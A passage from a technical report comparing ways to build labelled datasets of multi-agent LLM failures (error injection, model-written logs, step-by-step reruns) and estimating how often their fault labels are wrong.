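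Their dataset, CORRECT-Error, therefore needs two inputs: a large collection of successful runs and a smaller one of human-labelled failures. The successful runs come from a variant of Magentic-One working on seven sets of tasks, including questions that require facts from several documents, science questions and maths problems. A program pairs each success with the most similar labelled failure. A language model then does the transplant in two stages.

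In the first stage, the model receives both runs, the human label and a short description of how to recognise the error. It must find the place in the successful run that corresponds to the original mistake, explain how to reproduce the mistake there, and predict the effect on later steps. If there are several code executions in a row, the model may change only the output of the last one, presumably because a later correct result would otherwise replace the wrong one.

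In the second stage, the model rewrites the chosen message. Yu and colleagues use the model that wrote the original run so that the new message has the same style. Its instructions are to keep the agent's formatting, stay within what that agent could plausibly do, and confirm that the change is realistic and leads to a wrong final answer.

In the *Demon Slayer* log from Who&When, Assistant overlooked one film in a correct table. The model might transplant this error into a similar successful run, such as one that compares two lists of museums. It would pick the step where an agent counts the museums on both lists, and rewrite it so that the agent overlooks the last one. The label on the new log would be that agent and that step.

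Having the model confirm that the answer will be wrong is a weaker filter than checking the answer. Some injected errors did not change the final answer, and Yu and colleagues separate those runs from the rest in one experiment. A run that still succeeds has no decisive error, even though it contains an injected error. Anyone using the data for fault attribution would want to remove such runs first.

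Transplanting also carries over the limits of the human-labelled set. It can only copy errors that annotators have recorded, so it produces more examples of known kinds of failure but no new kinds. A doubtful human label does limited damage, because the new log's label records where the model made its change. The risk is that the model copies something that was never an error.

### Writing the whole log

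All these methods run real agents at some point. Zhu and colleagues needed training data for StepFinder, their small neural network, and had a language model write most of it. They first ran multi-agent systems on the training questions to collect some natural failures. They then gave the model a failed run, the question, the correct answer and the list of agents, and asked for another failed run with different reasoning and a different mistake. The model named the responsible agent and step along with the text of the new run.

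The version for algorithm-generated systems was trained on 17 synthetic logs for each of 92 questions (1,564 logs), and the version for hand-designed systems on 14 for each of 186 questions (2,604 logs), making 4,168 in total. Because the procedure starts from failures, it can include questions that the agents never answered correctly, which injection into successful runs cannot do. It is probably also the cheapest method, since the model can write a complete log without browsing the web or running code.

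The drawback is that the model invents the tool results as well as the agents' messages, so a search may return a page that never existed. Zhu and colleagues don't describe testing whether the labelled mistake would have caused the failure, and nobody could rerun the agents to check, because there is no recorded state to start from. The model may also make an accidental mistake before the one it names in the label. A few wrong labels matter less in training than in a test, and Zhu and colleagues evaluated StepFinder on the human-labelled logs of Who&When.

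### One question, three synthetic logs

The table shows how much the logs from three of the methods might differ for the exhibition question. In the successful run, Searcher reports the right date, Calculator counts 112 days, and the system answers 16 weeks. Under the injection plan for the regenerated run, Searcher has to withhold important information and Checker has to skip its verification. Both kinds of failure are on the MAST list. The model that writes a whole log starts from the failed run, which has the wrong opening date, and has to invent another mistake.

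| Step | Successful run | Run regenerated, as in Aegis | Error after exact replay, as in Who&When Pro | Log written by a model, as for StepFinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searcher finds the museum's page | Searcher finds a newspaper article | Same as the successful run | Searcher finds an invented page |
| 2 | The page lists a press preview on 3 March and the opening on 10 March | The article lists both dates | Same as the successful run | The invented page lists the opening on 10 March |
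| 3 | Searcher reports 10 March | Searcher reports 3 March without mentioning that it was for the press | Searcher reports 3 March | Searcher reports 10 March |
| 4 | Searcher reports 30 June | Searcher reports 30 June | Searcher reports 30 June | Searcher reports 30 June |
| 5 | Calculator counts 112 days | Calculator counts 119 days | Calculator counts 119 days | Calculator counts 98 days |
| 6 | Calculator gets 16 weeks | Calculator gets 17 weeks | Calculator gets 17 weeks | Calculator gets 14 weeks |
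| 7 | Checker repeats the arithmetic and approves | Checker approves without checking | Checker repeats the arithmetic and approves | Checker approves |
| 8 | Checker submits 16 weeks | Checker submits 17 weeks | Checker submits 17 weeks | Checker submits 14 weeks |
| Label | – | Searcher, withheld information; Checker, skipped verification | Searcher, step 3, and the type of error | Calculator, step 5 |

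The replayed log first differs from the successful run at the labelled step, so comparing the two isolates the effect of one change. The regenerated log already differs at step 1, for reasons unrelated to the injection. Its label also doesn't establish whether Checker's lapse was necessary for the failure. A Checker that repeated only the arithmetic, as in the successful run, would still have approved 17 weeks.

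How the manipulator works also affects what a judge can see. If the manipulator changed Searcher's input, a log that records only outputs shows Searcher leaving out a crucial fact for no visible reason. A complete log would contain the instruction to leave it out, and a judge could find the agent at fault by looking for that instruction. Dataset makers therefore have to decide which parts of the injection to remove from the log, a decision that natural failures don't require.

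Anyone can spot the mistake in the written log by counting the days between the two dates. But an annotator who followed the Who&When procedure and tried to open the page from step 2 would find nothing there.

### Planting faults in the environment

Researchers can also put the fault in the agents' environment and leave the agents unchanged. The TRACE benchmark for context debugging uses an artificial environment whose faults are known from the start. For the exhibition question, such an environment might contain a simulated museum website with two pages, one of which still shows an opening date that the museum later changed. The agents write every message in the resulting log themselves, and the researchers know which page is out of date.

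The people who plant the fault know less about which agent is to blame. Searcher may open the current page, in which case the planted fault has no effect and the run succeeds. If it opens the old page, the source of the failure is known, but people must still judge whether Searcher should have noticed the conflict, much as they must with natural failures. The method is therefore better for identifying which piece of information misled the system than for identifying which agent made the decisive error.

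### The methods compared

| Dataset | Starting point | Condition for keeping a log | What the label records | Failure logs | Yield or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, by Kong and colleagues | Successful runs from six frameworks | The run now fails | Agents and types of error, no step | 9,533 | 34% to 77% of attempts, depending on the framework |
| AgenTracer, injected part, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Successful runs from six frameworks | The run now fails | One agent, one step | Part of just over 2,000 | At most one log per successful run |
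| *Who&When Pro* | Successful runs from 15 frameworks, replayed up to the error | The run now fails | One agent, one step, type of error | 12,326 | – |
| CORRECT-Error, by Yu and colleagues | Successful runs and human-labelled failures | A model confirms that the error fits and will spoil the answer | One agent, one step | About 2,260 | More than 3 billion tokens |
| StepFinder's training data, by Zhu and colleagues | Failed runs | None described | One agent, one step | 4,168 | 14 or 17 logs per question |
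| TRACE | An artificial environment | – | The fault in the environment | – | – |

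## Can natural failures be labelled by machine instead?

The main alternative to planting errors is to keep natural failures and automate only the labelling. A program corrects one step of a failed run, lets the agents continue from there, and checks whether they now succeed. This tests a correction that annotators would otherwise have to imagine.

### Correcting one step at a time

Zhang, Wang and colleagues labelled the natural failures in the AgenTracer dataset this way. A language model called the analyser (they used DeepSeek-R1) receives the failed log, any error messages from tools or code, and the correct answer to the task. The search then goes through the log in order:

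1. The analyser proposes a small correction to the first step.
2. The agents continue from the corrected step, and the program checks the new outcome.
3. If the run fails again, the program restores the original step and repeats the test on the next one.
4. The first step whose correction brings success becomes the label, together with the agent that acted there.

In the paper's notation, Ω is 1 for success, so a step passes the test if Ω is 0 for the original run and 1 after the correction. (The printed formula swaps the two values.)

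The published prompt for the analyser doesn't quite fit this procedure, because it instructs the model to name the mistaken step itself and suggest a fix. If the program tested only the steps the analyser named, a success would show that the named step could be repaired, but repairing an earlier step might have worked too.

A 30-step log takes up to 30 reruns, or 15.5 on average if the decisive error is equally likely to be at any step. If every rerun also ends at step 30, testing all the steps means generating 29 + 28 + … + 0 = 435 new steps, more than 14 times the length of the log. Repeating each rerun five times raises the maximum to 150 reruns and 2,175 new steps.

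### Reruns that succeed by luck

AgenTracer's algorithm runs each correction once, and agents sometimes do better on a second attempt for reasons unrelated to the correction. Suppose the analyser rewords Searcher's first search in the exhibition run. Searcher then reads the museum's page again and this time happens to report 10 March. The run succeeds, so the algorithm labels step 1 as the fault, although the original search was fine.

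If each unhelpful correction succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one false success in the first n steps is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

For q = 5% and n = 10, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, so 40% of labels will be too early if the decisive error is at step 11. If it is at step 30, more than 75% will be too early.

Three studies give an idea of how large q is in practice. Luan and colleagues restarted each of their 536 failures once at a random node, with no evidence about what had gone wrong. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) rolled 55 failed runs back to a checkpoint and let the agent try again. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, collected 62 failures of agents in the simulated back office of an online shop, replayed the agent's own action at a random step, and let it continue.

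| What the agents restarted from | Reruns that succeeded | Chance of a false label within ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| A random node, web tasks | 3.7% | 32% |
| A checkpoint, tool-use tasks | 16% | 83% |
| A random step, back-office tasks | 27.7% | 96% |

The last column somewhat overstates the problem because it is calculated as if all failed runs were equally likely to succeed by chance when rerun, whereas some almost never recover and others recover easily. The success rate also depends on where the rerun starts. Canale and Soulis's failed runs succeeded only 3.5% of the time when restarted at the agent's first irreversible action, such as a refund, although this figure is biased downwards because they had used the same reruns to select the failures.

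An intervention can raise the success rate without correcting a particular mistake. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair*, an instruction to check the work again raised it from 16% to 36%. A rerun can also produce the accepted answer without solving the task. Luan and colleagues describe a task about how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve. The agents never found the weather records, but in one rerun they gave the accepted answer, 30%, and acknowledged that they had relied on general historical patterns.

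Repeating each test reduces false labels, but much more effectively when q is low. If a correction has to succeed in at least three of five reruns, the chance of a false label within ten steps falls from 40% to about 1% for q = 5%, but is still 76% for q = 27.7%.

When luck is that common, the program also needs a control. Canale and Soulis run five continuations with the correction and five that replay the agent's original action at the same step, and count only the difference between the two sets. This would double the maximum for a 30-step log to 300 reruns.

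One of their failures shows how unstable a label from single reruns could be. An agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the run failed because the email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Nine of 13 models chose to rewrite the email at step 43, and their corrections each succeeded in at least four of five continuations, compared with one for the placebo. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Haiku 5.5 instead made the agent look up an order at step 34, which worked in three of five continuations, compared with none for the placebo. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also chose step 34 but made the agent look up a different order, which worked only once. A search that tried step 34 once could therefore label it or pass over it, depending on luck and on which order the analyser picked.

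### Corrections that are too good or too weak

The analyser needs the correct answer to write useful corrections, but it can easily reveal too much in them. It might change the first search in the exhibition run to "exhibition opening on 10 March". The run would probably succeed, and Searcher's first step would be blamed even though it was sound. AgenTracer's instruction not to reveal the complete solution doesn't prevent this, because a single date is only part of it.

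Other designs leave less room for leaks. In ReplayRCA, the model that proposes the correction never sees the right answer and can supply only one tool call, from which the program removes or shortens any free text. *When Failures Propagate* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions through several rounds of searching, tests one kind of repair by rerunning the agent's original query on a clean collection of documents, so no model has to write the repair.

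A weak analyser causes the opposite error. If it fails to flag 3 March as wrong, the search moves past step 3 to step 7. A correction there that sends Checker back to the museum's page does work, so the label names Checker.

Let c be the probability that the analyser's correction at the true step t succeeds. With one rerun per step, the label is right with probability

(1 − q)ᵗ⁻¹ × c.

For q = 5% and c = 70%, this probability is 63% if the error is at step 3 and 42% if it is at step 11. By comparison, judging by SymFail's agreement figures, a trained annotator finds the right node about 90% of the time.

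Nobody has measured c for AgenTracer. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' own tests, DeepSeek-R1 found only 13% of the labelled steps in Who&When's Magentic-One logs and 31% in the CaptainAgent logs, even when given the correct answer to the task. Trying every step compensates for a model's failure to locate the right one, but not for poor corrections. Newer models should do better, but the choice of settings still matters. In ReplayRCA, Claude Haiku 5.5's corrections beat the placebo by 32 percentage points at one level of reasoning effort and by 47 at a higher one.

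### Failures that drop out

Failures that can't be repaired by a single correction get no label, so the dataset over-represents failures that are easy to repair. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report 4,655 collected runs and 2,476 labelled ones, but these totals include injected failures as well as natural ones, so they don't show how many natural failures were left out.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a similar method, which tries three corrections at each step and accepts the step if any of them works. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, or 43%, and left the other 744 unrepaired.

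| Tasks | Failures | Repaired | Share of all failures | Share of repaired failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 330 | 52% | 25% | 31% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 488 | 41% | 38% | 36% |
| Medical browsing (MedBrowseComp) | 335 | 44% | 26% | 27% |
| Hard web questions (SealQA Hard) | 146 | 22% | 11% | 6% |

A dataset made from the repaired failures would have half the share of hard web questions and more school maths. Bonagiri and colleagues explain that arithmetic failures usually come from one miscalculated step, while many of the web failures come from information that the agent never found. The same selection probably happens within each set of tasks as well, where it is harder to see. (The repair rates are themselves uncertain, because only the programming runs were actually executed after a correction. For the other tasks, a model predicted the outcome.)

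Better analysers would reduce the losses but couldn't eliminate them. Five of the 62 failures in ReplayRCA were not solved by any of the 13 models. Canale and Soulis suggest that some failures combine several independent mistakes, in which case a single correction can't help.

Some failures have no stable location either. *Before the Fall* replays failed runs from different points to find how much of the opening is needed to make failure persist. This method located 13 of 25 natural failures. Of the rest, five failed even when the agent started from the beginning, and seven gave unstable results. These 12 should be left without a step label, but a search that stops at the first success might have given some of them one.

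### Testing a suspicion with DoVer

A search through every step is unnecessary if someone already suspects a particular one. Ma, Zhang and colleagues, who had found many Who&When labels uncertain, designed DoVer to test such suspicions. DoVer works in four stages:

1. A language model divides the failed run into attempts, starting a new one wherever the agents made a new plan.
2. For each attempt, the model names a suspected agent and step and gives a reason.
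3. It turns the suspicion into a change to the main agent's plan or to its instructions to another agent.
4. The system restores a checkpoint from just before the suspected step, makes the change, and continues. It does this three times.

DoVer classifies a suspicion as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. If fewer succeed, but at least two runs carried out the change, DoVer measures how many more milestones of a human solution they reached. The suspicion is partly validated if progress exceeds 20% and refuted if it doesn't. The remaining suspicions are inconclusive, usually because the agents didn't follow the new instruction.

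Ma, Zhang and colleagues had to collect new failures for their experiments because the published Who&When logs don't contain enough information to restart the agents. They used GPT-4o, running Magentic-One on three sets of web tasks and a different framework on a set of maths problems.

| Tasks | Changes tested | Runs that succeeded | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
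| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| GAIA questions from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| Other GAIA questions, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |
| GSMPlus (maths) | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

The paper concludes that DoVer verifies or falsifies most suspicions, but on the web tasks it validated or refuted only 95 of 234. The inconclusive results were still useful. Several occurred because a web-browsing agent couldn't jump to the bottom of a page or read PDF files. After the researchers fixed both problems, DoVer solved three of the tasks that had been inconclusive.

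DoVer has no placebo, so we don't know how many suspicions it validated by luck. If each rerun had a 5% chance of succeeding despite a wrong suspicion (q = 5%), the suspicion would pass the two-out-of-three test less than 1% of the time. With q = 27.7%, it would pass 19% of the time, which is more than the share of suspicions DoVer validated on the two harder sets. A refuted suspicion may also have been correct, because the change may have been a poor repair.

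### REFLECT and Causal Agent Replay

*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the result of a rerun to revise the original diagnosis. The method identifies a suspect step, writes a repair based on that diagnosis, and replays the run with the repair. If the outcome changes, it uses the difference between the two runs as evidence for the final attribution. The method located errors more accurately than others using the same model on all four benchmarks tested, with the largest gains on logs of structured tool use.

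Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that REFLECT also has controls, a placebo and a repair at the wrong step. The controls run at a temperature of 0.2 and the real repair at 0, so temperature could account for part of any difference between their results.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reruns a step instead of correcting it. The program keeps everything before the step unchanged, has the same agent decide the step again, and lets the run continue. It repeats this many times to estimate how often the run still fails. No model needs the right answer, so the answer cannot leak, but the program still needs a way to detect failure.

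Redrawing an early step also gives the agents another chance at every later step, so harmless early steps seem to matter. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a new decision still makes a statistically clear difference. In the exhibition run, that could well be Checker's approval at step 7, whereas the Who&When rule picks Searcher at step 3. The method also can't detect a mistake the agent makes every time. If Searcher always confuses the two dates, redrawing step 3 just repeats the mistake.

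For failures that need two mistakes, Shah divides responsibility using Shapley values, which average how much each step adds to the risk of failure. In one test, the run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong with probability 0.3 when redrawn. With both redrawn, the risk is 0.09. Keeping the first mistake raises it to 0.3, an increase of 0.21. If the second mistake is already kept, keeping the first raises the risk from 0.3 to 1, an increase of 0.70. The average increase is 0.455 for each step. The program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps, and about zero for an irrelevant third step. So far, Shah has checked the method's accuracy only on small artificial models like this one, where the right answer is known.

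### Judges that only imagine the correction

Many judges use the same definition of a decisive error without rerunning anything. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's examples include AgentLocate and the method in *RAFFLES* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2025). Such a judge reads the log and reasons about what would have happened after a correction. It may correctly infer that 10 March would have led Calculator to 16 weeks, but it can't observe whether Calculator would then have made a new mistake. *When Failures Propagate* makes the same objection to edited logs in general, which can't show whether an agent would have passed a fault on or recovered from it.

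Canale and Soulis compared the two standards on their 62 failures. GPT-6 Astra agreed most often with the step that other models chose (87% of the time) but ranked eighth on how much its corrections helped. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.43. This suggests that agreement among judges is a poor substitute for testing the corrections, although some of the gap arises because a repair needs a good action as well as the right step, and the differences in repair scores between the models were not statistically significant.

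Reruns are most practical for maths, programming and simulated environments, where a program can check the outcome and easily restore the earlier state. Even there, developers have to add checkpoints to the agents' framework, which Ma, Zhang and colleagues found took considerable work. The restored state also has to match the original closely enough.

Live websites are harder to replay. In one of Luan and colleagues' cases, Wikipedia answered a request during the original run but rejected the same one during the replay with a "too many requests" error. Stored responses help only until the corrected agent opens a page that the original run never visited. A placebo run on the same day would at least show when a website has changed for everyone.

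Irreversible actions set a firmer limit on rerunning failures. Canale and Soulis can repeat a refund because the shop, the customers and the money are simulated, and Shah excludes real tools with side effects. A company could rerun a failed customer-service case in a copy of its systems with payments and email disconnected. Without such a copy, it has to rely on people or models to read the log.

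## When is the label of an injected failure correct?

Knowing where an error is doesn't establish that it caused the failure. However, Kong and colleagues describe the labels on their injected failures as "known by construction", and Zhang, Wang and colleagues call the corrupted step the decisive error "by definition" if the run then fails.

The label on an injected failure is correct only if four things are true:

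- The run would have succeeded without the injection.
- Nothing that matters changed before the injected step.
- The injected error caused the failure.
- No later, unrelated mistake caused it instead.

Suppose a program makes Searcher repeat its web search in the exhibition task. The repeat does no harm, but Calculator then happens to count both the opening and closing days, gets 113 days, and rounds up to 17 weeks. The run has failed, so the log goes into the dataset with a label that attributes the failure to Searcher's redundant step.

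An earlier mistake in the successful run can also make the label wrong. Suppose the user asked for every date to be confirmed on a second website, and Searcher skipped this step. The omission did no harm because the date was right. If a program then changes 10 March to 3 March, checking a second website would have exposed the error and saved the run. If the decisive error is defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would save the run, it is the skipped confirmation, not the injected date.

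### The share of false labels

Let e be the probability that the injected error makes the run fail, and b the probability that the run fails for some other reason. If the two are independent, the injected error causes a failure with probability e. With probability (1 − e)b, it does no harm and the run fails anyway. A filter that keeps every failed run can't tell these cases apart, so the share of false labels is

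(1 − e)b / (e + (1 − e)b).

Suppose the injected error causes a failure in 30% of runs (e = 0.3), and 10% of the other runs fail for another reason (b = 0.1). Of 1,000 attempts, 300 fail because of the injected error and 70 fail for another reason. The dataset receives all 370 logs, so 19% of its labels are false. With e = 0.5 and b = 0.05, there are 500 correct labels and 25 false ones, so 5% are false.

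| Injected error causes failure (e) | b = 1% | b = 5% | b = 10% | b = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 31% | 47% | 64% |
| 30% | 2% | 10% | 19% | 32% |
| 50% | 1% | 5% | 9% | 17% |

Errors from which the agents usually recover have the least reliable labels. These are often the subtle errors that a demanding test should include.

Of the 300 runs that the injected error ruined, 30 would also have failed for another reason, so correcting the injected error alone would not have made them succeed. If a stricter count treats those labels as false too, the share of false labels rises to b / (e + (1 − e)b), which is 27% in this example.

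Dataset makers don't observe e directly. They observe F, the share of all attempts that fail. Since F = e + (1 − e)b, the share of false labels can also be written as

b(1 − F) / (F(1 − b)).

Kong and colleagues report F for five of the frameworks in Aegis, so only b is missing.

| Framework | Attempts that failed (F) | False labels if b = 5% | False labels if b = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Debate | 76.5% | 2% | 3% |
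| Magentic-One | 54.5% | 4% | 9% |
| MacNet | 51.4% | 5% | 11% |
| AgentVerse | 43.8% | 7% | 14% |
| DyLAN | 34.1% | 10% | 21% |

About 500 of the 9,052 logs from these frameworks would have a false label if b were 5%, and about 1,050 if it were 10%. b probably varies a lot between tasks. It should be low for school maths and higher for GAIA, where agents have more chances to go wrong and a language model checks the answers.

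### How to estimate b

The obvious way to estimate b is to rerun the successful tasks without an injection and measure the share that fail. Some will fail because the system solves them only some of the time. Suppose a system always solves half of its tasks and solves each of the others half the time. Two thirds of the collected successes then come from the reliable tasks and one third from the others. In a complete rerun, half of that third will fail, so b is one sixth, or about 17%.

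The estimate needs many reruns. If five of 100 fail, the 95% interval for b runs from 2% to 11%, so between 4% and 24% of the labels for DyLAN could be false. With 50 failures in 1,000 reruns, the range for false labels narrows to between 8% and 14%.

A control also has to resemble the injected run. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) points out that agents may write different reports when a system runs again, so a changed outcome may come from those reports. It therefore freezes the part of the run before the change and continues from there in three versions: one intact, one with the change, and one with the change undone. Failures of the intact version estimate b for the rest of the run. The third version checks that undoing the change restores success.

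#### Estimating b for a single log

An average value of b doesn't identify which labels are wrong. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restart an agent from successive points in a failed run and estimate its chance of success from each one. For an injected failure, that chance should be high just before the injected step and low just after it. If the chance was already low before that step, the label is doubtful.

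Shen and colleagues applied this test to natural failures of two coding agents. Four advanced language models had marked the steps where the runs seemed to go wrong. At 66% of those steps, the agent's chance of success did not drop. A mistake that looks serious to a reader may therefore make little difference to the outcome, and the same could be true of an injected mistake.

Testing every log takes many reruns, however. Even if five continuations without an injection all succeed, b could still be 45%, so a few reruns can show that a run is very unstable but not that it is stable.

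#### Retrying until a run fails

AgenTracer's procedure has no control without an injection, and its repeated attempts on the same successful run can increase the share of false labels.

Suppose an injected error causes failure 60% of the time in half of the runs and never in the other half, with b = 5%. With one attempt per run, 10% of the labels are false. With up to five attempts, each run in which the error never causes failure still has a 23% chance of producing a failure log, and the label on that log is always false. The overall share of false labels rises to 21%. Limiting retries helps, as does repeating the injection at the same step to see whether the failure recurs.

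### Temperature 0 does not make b zero

At temperature 0, the setting Kong and colleagues rely on, a model always chooses the word with the highest score. But Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite evidence that its output can still change with the hardware and the number of requests the server handles together. Both affect how the computer rounds its calculations. If two words have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can reverse their order, and the rest of the text may then change too.

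Pakhomov and Nijkamp also sent identical requests with the same seed to a model hosted by an outside company. None of the four comparable pairs of answers matched, while a server they controlled reproduced all 34 calls. The test was small and used a temperature of 1, and the company may have ignored the seed. Still, the test shows that setting a seed does not guarantee the same output. Tools can also vary between runs.

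Labels can be false even when the system is deterministic. If Searcher repeats its search, Calculator receives a longer conversation and may count the days differently, which would never happen in an identical rerun. Repeating the original run would therefore give a b of zero, even though harmless changes often make the system fail.

A better control for this problem is a harmless edit at the same step, such as one that changes the wording of Searcher's message but keeps the date. The placebo that Canale and Soulis use replays the agent's own action, so it measures luck but not the effect of editing a message. Dataset makers could run both controls. If the harmless edit causes failures and the replay doesn't, the system is sensitive to wording, and blaming the content of the injected error would be a mistake.

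### When the steps before the error change

Changes in the agents' behaviour before the injected error, which can occur when a program restarts the task, are called prefix drift. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, *Who&When Pro* criticises both Aegis and AgenTracer for allowing it, but gives no figure for how often it happens. (AgenTracer's formal definition simulates only the steps after the changed action.)

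Drift is most dangerous when the injected error comes late. Suppose a run has 30 steps and each regenerated step has a 0.5% chance of introducing a fatal mistake. If every step except the injected one is regenerated, the chance of at least one such mistake is b = 1 − 0.995²⁹, or about 14%. Exact replay of the steps before the injection removes their share of this risk.

| Injected step | b if the whole run is new | b after exact replay |
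|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 13% |
| 15 | 14% | 7% |
| 25 | 14% | 2% |

Exact replay hardly helps when the error is at step 3, because the agents still take 27 new steps and could make another mistake in any of them. Jin and colleagues describe the labels in *Who&When Pro* as causally grounded because the dataset keeps only runs that fail after the injection. But this rule also keeps runs in which the injected error was harmless and the agents later failed for an unrelated reason. The dataset's labels should be more reliable than those from complete reruns, but how much more depends on where in the run the errors are.

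### Does a restored run match the original?

Exact replay has to restore the state of any random number generator as well as browser sessions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in AgentCE-Bench, a simulated environment in which tool calls sometimes fail at random. They saved snapshots of 24 states from the middle of runs, then compared each original continuation with one from the restored snapshot. A fixed program chose the actions, so differences could not come from a language model.

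The restored runs differed from the live ones in 9 of 24 states when tool calls failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time, even though five restored copies of each snapshot had identical digital fingerprints. The fingerprint check had also caught all 45 small changes that the researchers made on purpose.

The snapshots did not record how far the live run had advanced through its sequence of random numbers. A restored run started that sequence from the beginning, so different tool calls failed. All five copies restarted it in the same way, so they agreed with one another. When the researchers also restored the position in the sequence, every difference disappeared. Rebuilding the state by executing the recorded steps again also worked, because those steps used up the same random numbers. A replay that substitutes stored tool results may not use them up, since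 the tools don't run.

None of these differences changed the final outcome, because the program retried failed calls until they worked. The experiment shows that agreement between restored copies is a poor test of whether they match the original, but because the outcome stayed the same, it doesn't show that injected labels are wrong. A language-model agent might change its plan after a failed call, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure that.

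#### A larger test on failed runs

*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* extends this work to 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated collection of phone apps. The researchers re-executed each run's recorded code under two conditions. One used the original settings as far as they could reconstruct them, and the other also reset the random number generator before every interaction.

| What had to match the original | Reconstructed settings | Generator also reset |
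|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test results | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and test results | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Test results only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Most mismatches were less serious than they appear in the top row. In 25 of the 29 runs that failed the full check with the reconstructed settings, the output first differed in the expiry time of a login token. A different expiry time doesn't affect code that is already written, although a live agent might respond to it.

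Matching on every check wasn't always enough either. One run with 20 logins passed both with the reconstructed settings and with the generator reset, but the first created a new token at each login and the second produced the same token every time. A short program added to the run then logged out and tried to create a playlist with the first token. It succeeded in one version and got an authorisation error in the other. An injected run that continued from the wrong version could fail at this point, and its label would still blame the injected error.

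Long runs were particularly hard to reproduce. With the reconstructed settings, only 4 of the 24 runs with at least 20 interactions passed the full check. Long runs also tended to have repeated logins, so length may not have been the cause.

#### A proposed reporting standard

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who attributes a failure to something in an agent's history should report evidence from an actual intervention, along with a measured rate of agreement between restored and original runs. They call this measurement a replay certificate. It can take two forms:

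- For exact replay, the restored run receives the same random numbers as an unedited live run, and the two must match step by step.
- For statistical replay, repeated restored runs must give results close enough to those of live runs, within a margin that the researchers set beforehand.

Researchers would also have to show that their check can detect a mismatch. Alternatively, they could validate an attribution method on a representative set of cases already tested by intervention.

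Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no certificate in the work they reviewed, including *Who&When Pro*, DoVer, REFLECT and Causal Agent Replay. The standard seems reasonable for datasets that rely on replay, but the statistical version may require many runs. For their own planned experiment, they estimate that establishing agreement within five percentage points would take about 1,500 independent pairs of runs. Exact replay needs fewer runs but may be impossible with a hosted model.

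The experiments also revealed a mistake that a certificate would catch. In one AppWorld test, the program restored a database file but kept using an older copy in memory. No error message appeared, and the mistake was found only by comparing the restored contents with the original.

### Labels that list several errors

Because Aegis labels list every planted error, they can include many that did no harm. Suppose a plan contains three errors, each with an independent 30% chance of making the run fail, and b is zero. The run fails 65.7% of the time. Among the failed runs, each planted error was harmful with probability 0.3/0.657, or 46%. More than half of the errors in the labels therefore had no effect, even though every label includes at least one harmful error. In about a third of the failed runs, at least two errors were each enough to cause the failure, so correcting only one would not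 prevent it.

The same calculation gives rough estimates for the frameworks in Aegis, assuming that every corrupted agent has the same independent chance of making the run fail. About 70% of the agents named in LLM Debate labels did enough damage to cause the failure alone. For MacNet, where the plans corrupt nearly every agent, the figure is 35%. The problem does not arise for Magentic-One because its plans corrupt one agent on average.

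Errors can also cause a failure in combination, which the calculation ignores. For example, a wrong date from Searcher may cause a failure only if Checker also skips its check, and in that case both names belong in the label.

Removing one planted error at a time and rerunning the task would identify which errors were necessary for the failure. For all of Aegis, that would take 24,843 reruns even without repetitions. This method would still miss cases where two errors were each sufficient, because removing either one leaves the other in place. Detecting those cases also requires runs with each error alone. Planting one error per run is simpler, but it leaves out failures that need a combination of errors.

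### Errors planted through an agent's instructions

When Aegis plants an error by changing an agent's input, the new instructions explicitly tell the agent to misbehave. For one type of failure, the agent must ignore all suggestions from other agents, and for another, it must hide essential details from them. According to Xu and Gao, *Who&When Pro* also injects errors by adding an instruction to an agent's prompt at a single step.

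When an agent follows such an instruction, the label can still name the right step, since replacing the harmful action with a correct one could save the run. It is less clear whether the agent is responsible, because it did what it was told. If Searcher withholds a date because its prompt told it to, the developer should fix the prompt, but if it does so despite a good prompt, the developer may need a different model or an additional check. A log that contains only the agents' outputs can look the same in both cases.

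The label may also describe an error that never happened, because an agent can ignore or misunderstand its instruction. Suppose Searcher is told to hide the opening date but reports it correctly, and Calculator then makes an unrelated mistake. The run fails, and the label from the plan is that Searcher withheld information, even though the log contains the date. Kong and colleagues refined the labels for systems such as DyLAN after the runs, because the participating agents can change. They don't describe a similar check of whether each agent obeyed its instruction.

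The other method, replacing an agent's response, guarantees that the planted text appears in the log, but that text can contradict what happened. If an agent has already sent an email and the program rewrites its message to say that it sent nothing, later agents may fail because of the contradiction, which could not have arisen in the same way without the injection. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn of the reverse problem, in which researchers repair an error in the recorded history but leave its effects in the environment.

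### What experts confirmed about the Aegis labels

Kong and colleagues had three experts examine 100 randomly chosen logs from the Aegis test set. Without seeing the labels, each expert independently classified the main error in each log as one of the 14 types in MAST. Agreement among the experts, measured by kappa, was 0.85. Kong and colleagues then treated the injection program as a fourth annotator, and its average agreement with the experts was 0.81.

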